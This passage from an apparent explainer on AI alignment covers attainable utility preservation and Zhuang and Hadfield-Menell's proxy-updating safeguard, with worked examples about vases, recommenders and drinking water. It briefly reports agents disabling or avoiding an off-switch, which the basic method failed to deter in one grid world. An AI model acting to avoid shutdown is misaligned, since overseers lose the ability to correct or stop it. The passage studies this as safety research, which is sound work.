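Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, try to protect missing objectives without inferring them. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could still achieve after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

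R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets the strength of this penalty, not of an L1 penalty on weights. Suppose that after doing nothing a robot could achieve 10, 8 and 2 on three auxiliary rewards, and that breaking a vase lowers the second to 3. With λ at 0.67, breaking the vase costs 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17. At their default discount factor of 0.996, a ten-step detour reduces a final reward of 1 by only about 0.04, so the robot should go around the vase unless the detour brings large penalties of its own.

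The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would allow an agent to avoid being switched off, since doing so makes it better able to pursue almost any reward.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, with dangers such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or bumping into a person. As few as five random auxiliary rewards discouraged side effects. The basic version failed in the world with an off-switch because disabling the switch changed the attainable rewards only slightly at that moment and much more later. In 2020 Turner and other researchers tested a version in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life.

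The method relies on a correlation between the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary rewards and its ability to pursue the right one. It doesn't require the true reward to be linear or to belong to the auxiliary set. The correlation is plausible for broken vases. But a car that passes close to a cyclist without touching her, or drives noisily at night, may have exactly the same options afterwards. The penalty would then be close to zero, even though the driver minds both.

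Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse an ideal safeguard, in which the robot can hold every attribute outside its proxy at its current level. If the proxy matches the person's utility while those attributes stay fixed, any gain in the proxy also raises that utility. They acknowledge that this is hard to do when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

They also let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. If it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can keep giving it proxies that cover the attributes with the highest sensitivities. Utility then keeps rising until too many attributes are tied for the highest sensitivity.

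Combining the two ideas leads to the best possible state. At each update, the proxy covers only the two attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the robot holds the others fixed. For example, suppose the recommender whose four attributes have squares that add up to at most 100 starts at (2, 4, 4, 8), where utility is 18. Trading the first attribute against the fourth brings both to 5.83 and raises utility to 19.66. Two more trades, each between a 4 and a 5.83, raise utility to 19.83 and then to 20, the maximum.

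Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof requires a concave utility function and a convex resource constraint, and they don't test the method on people. The proof also assumes that the person can tell which attributes matter most and least at each update, including those outside the current proxy. The method therefore suits someone who knows all her objectives but can't write them into one reward. It doesn't help with an objective she doesn't realise is at stake.

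The proxy also has to reflect how an attribute's value changes as it becomes scarce. The townspeople with safe drinking water would currently rank it among the attributes whose changes matter least to them, so the robot might start trading it away. The robot stops while the supply is still good if the proxy includes the full curve of the water's value. With a weighted sum that uses today's small weight on water, it keeps going until the next update, and the damage depends on how soon that comes.
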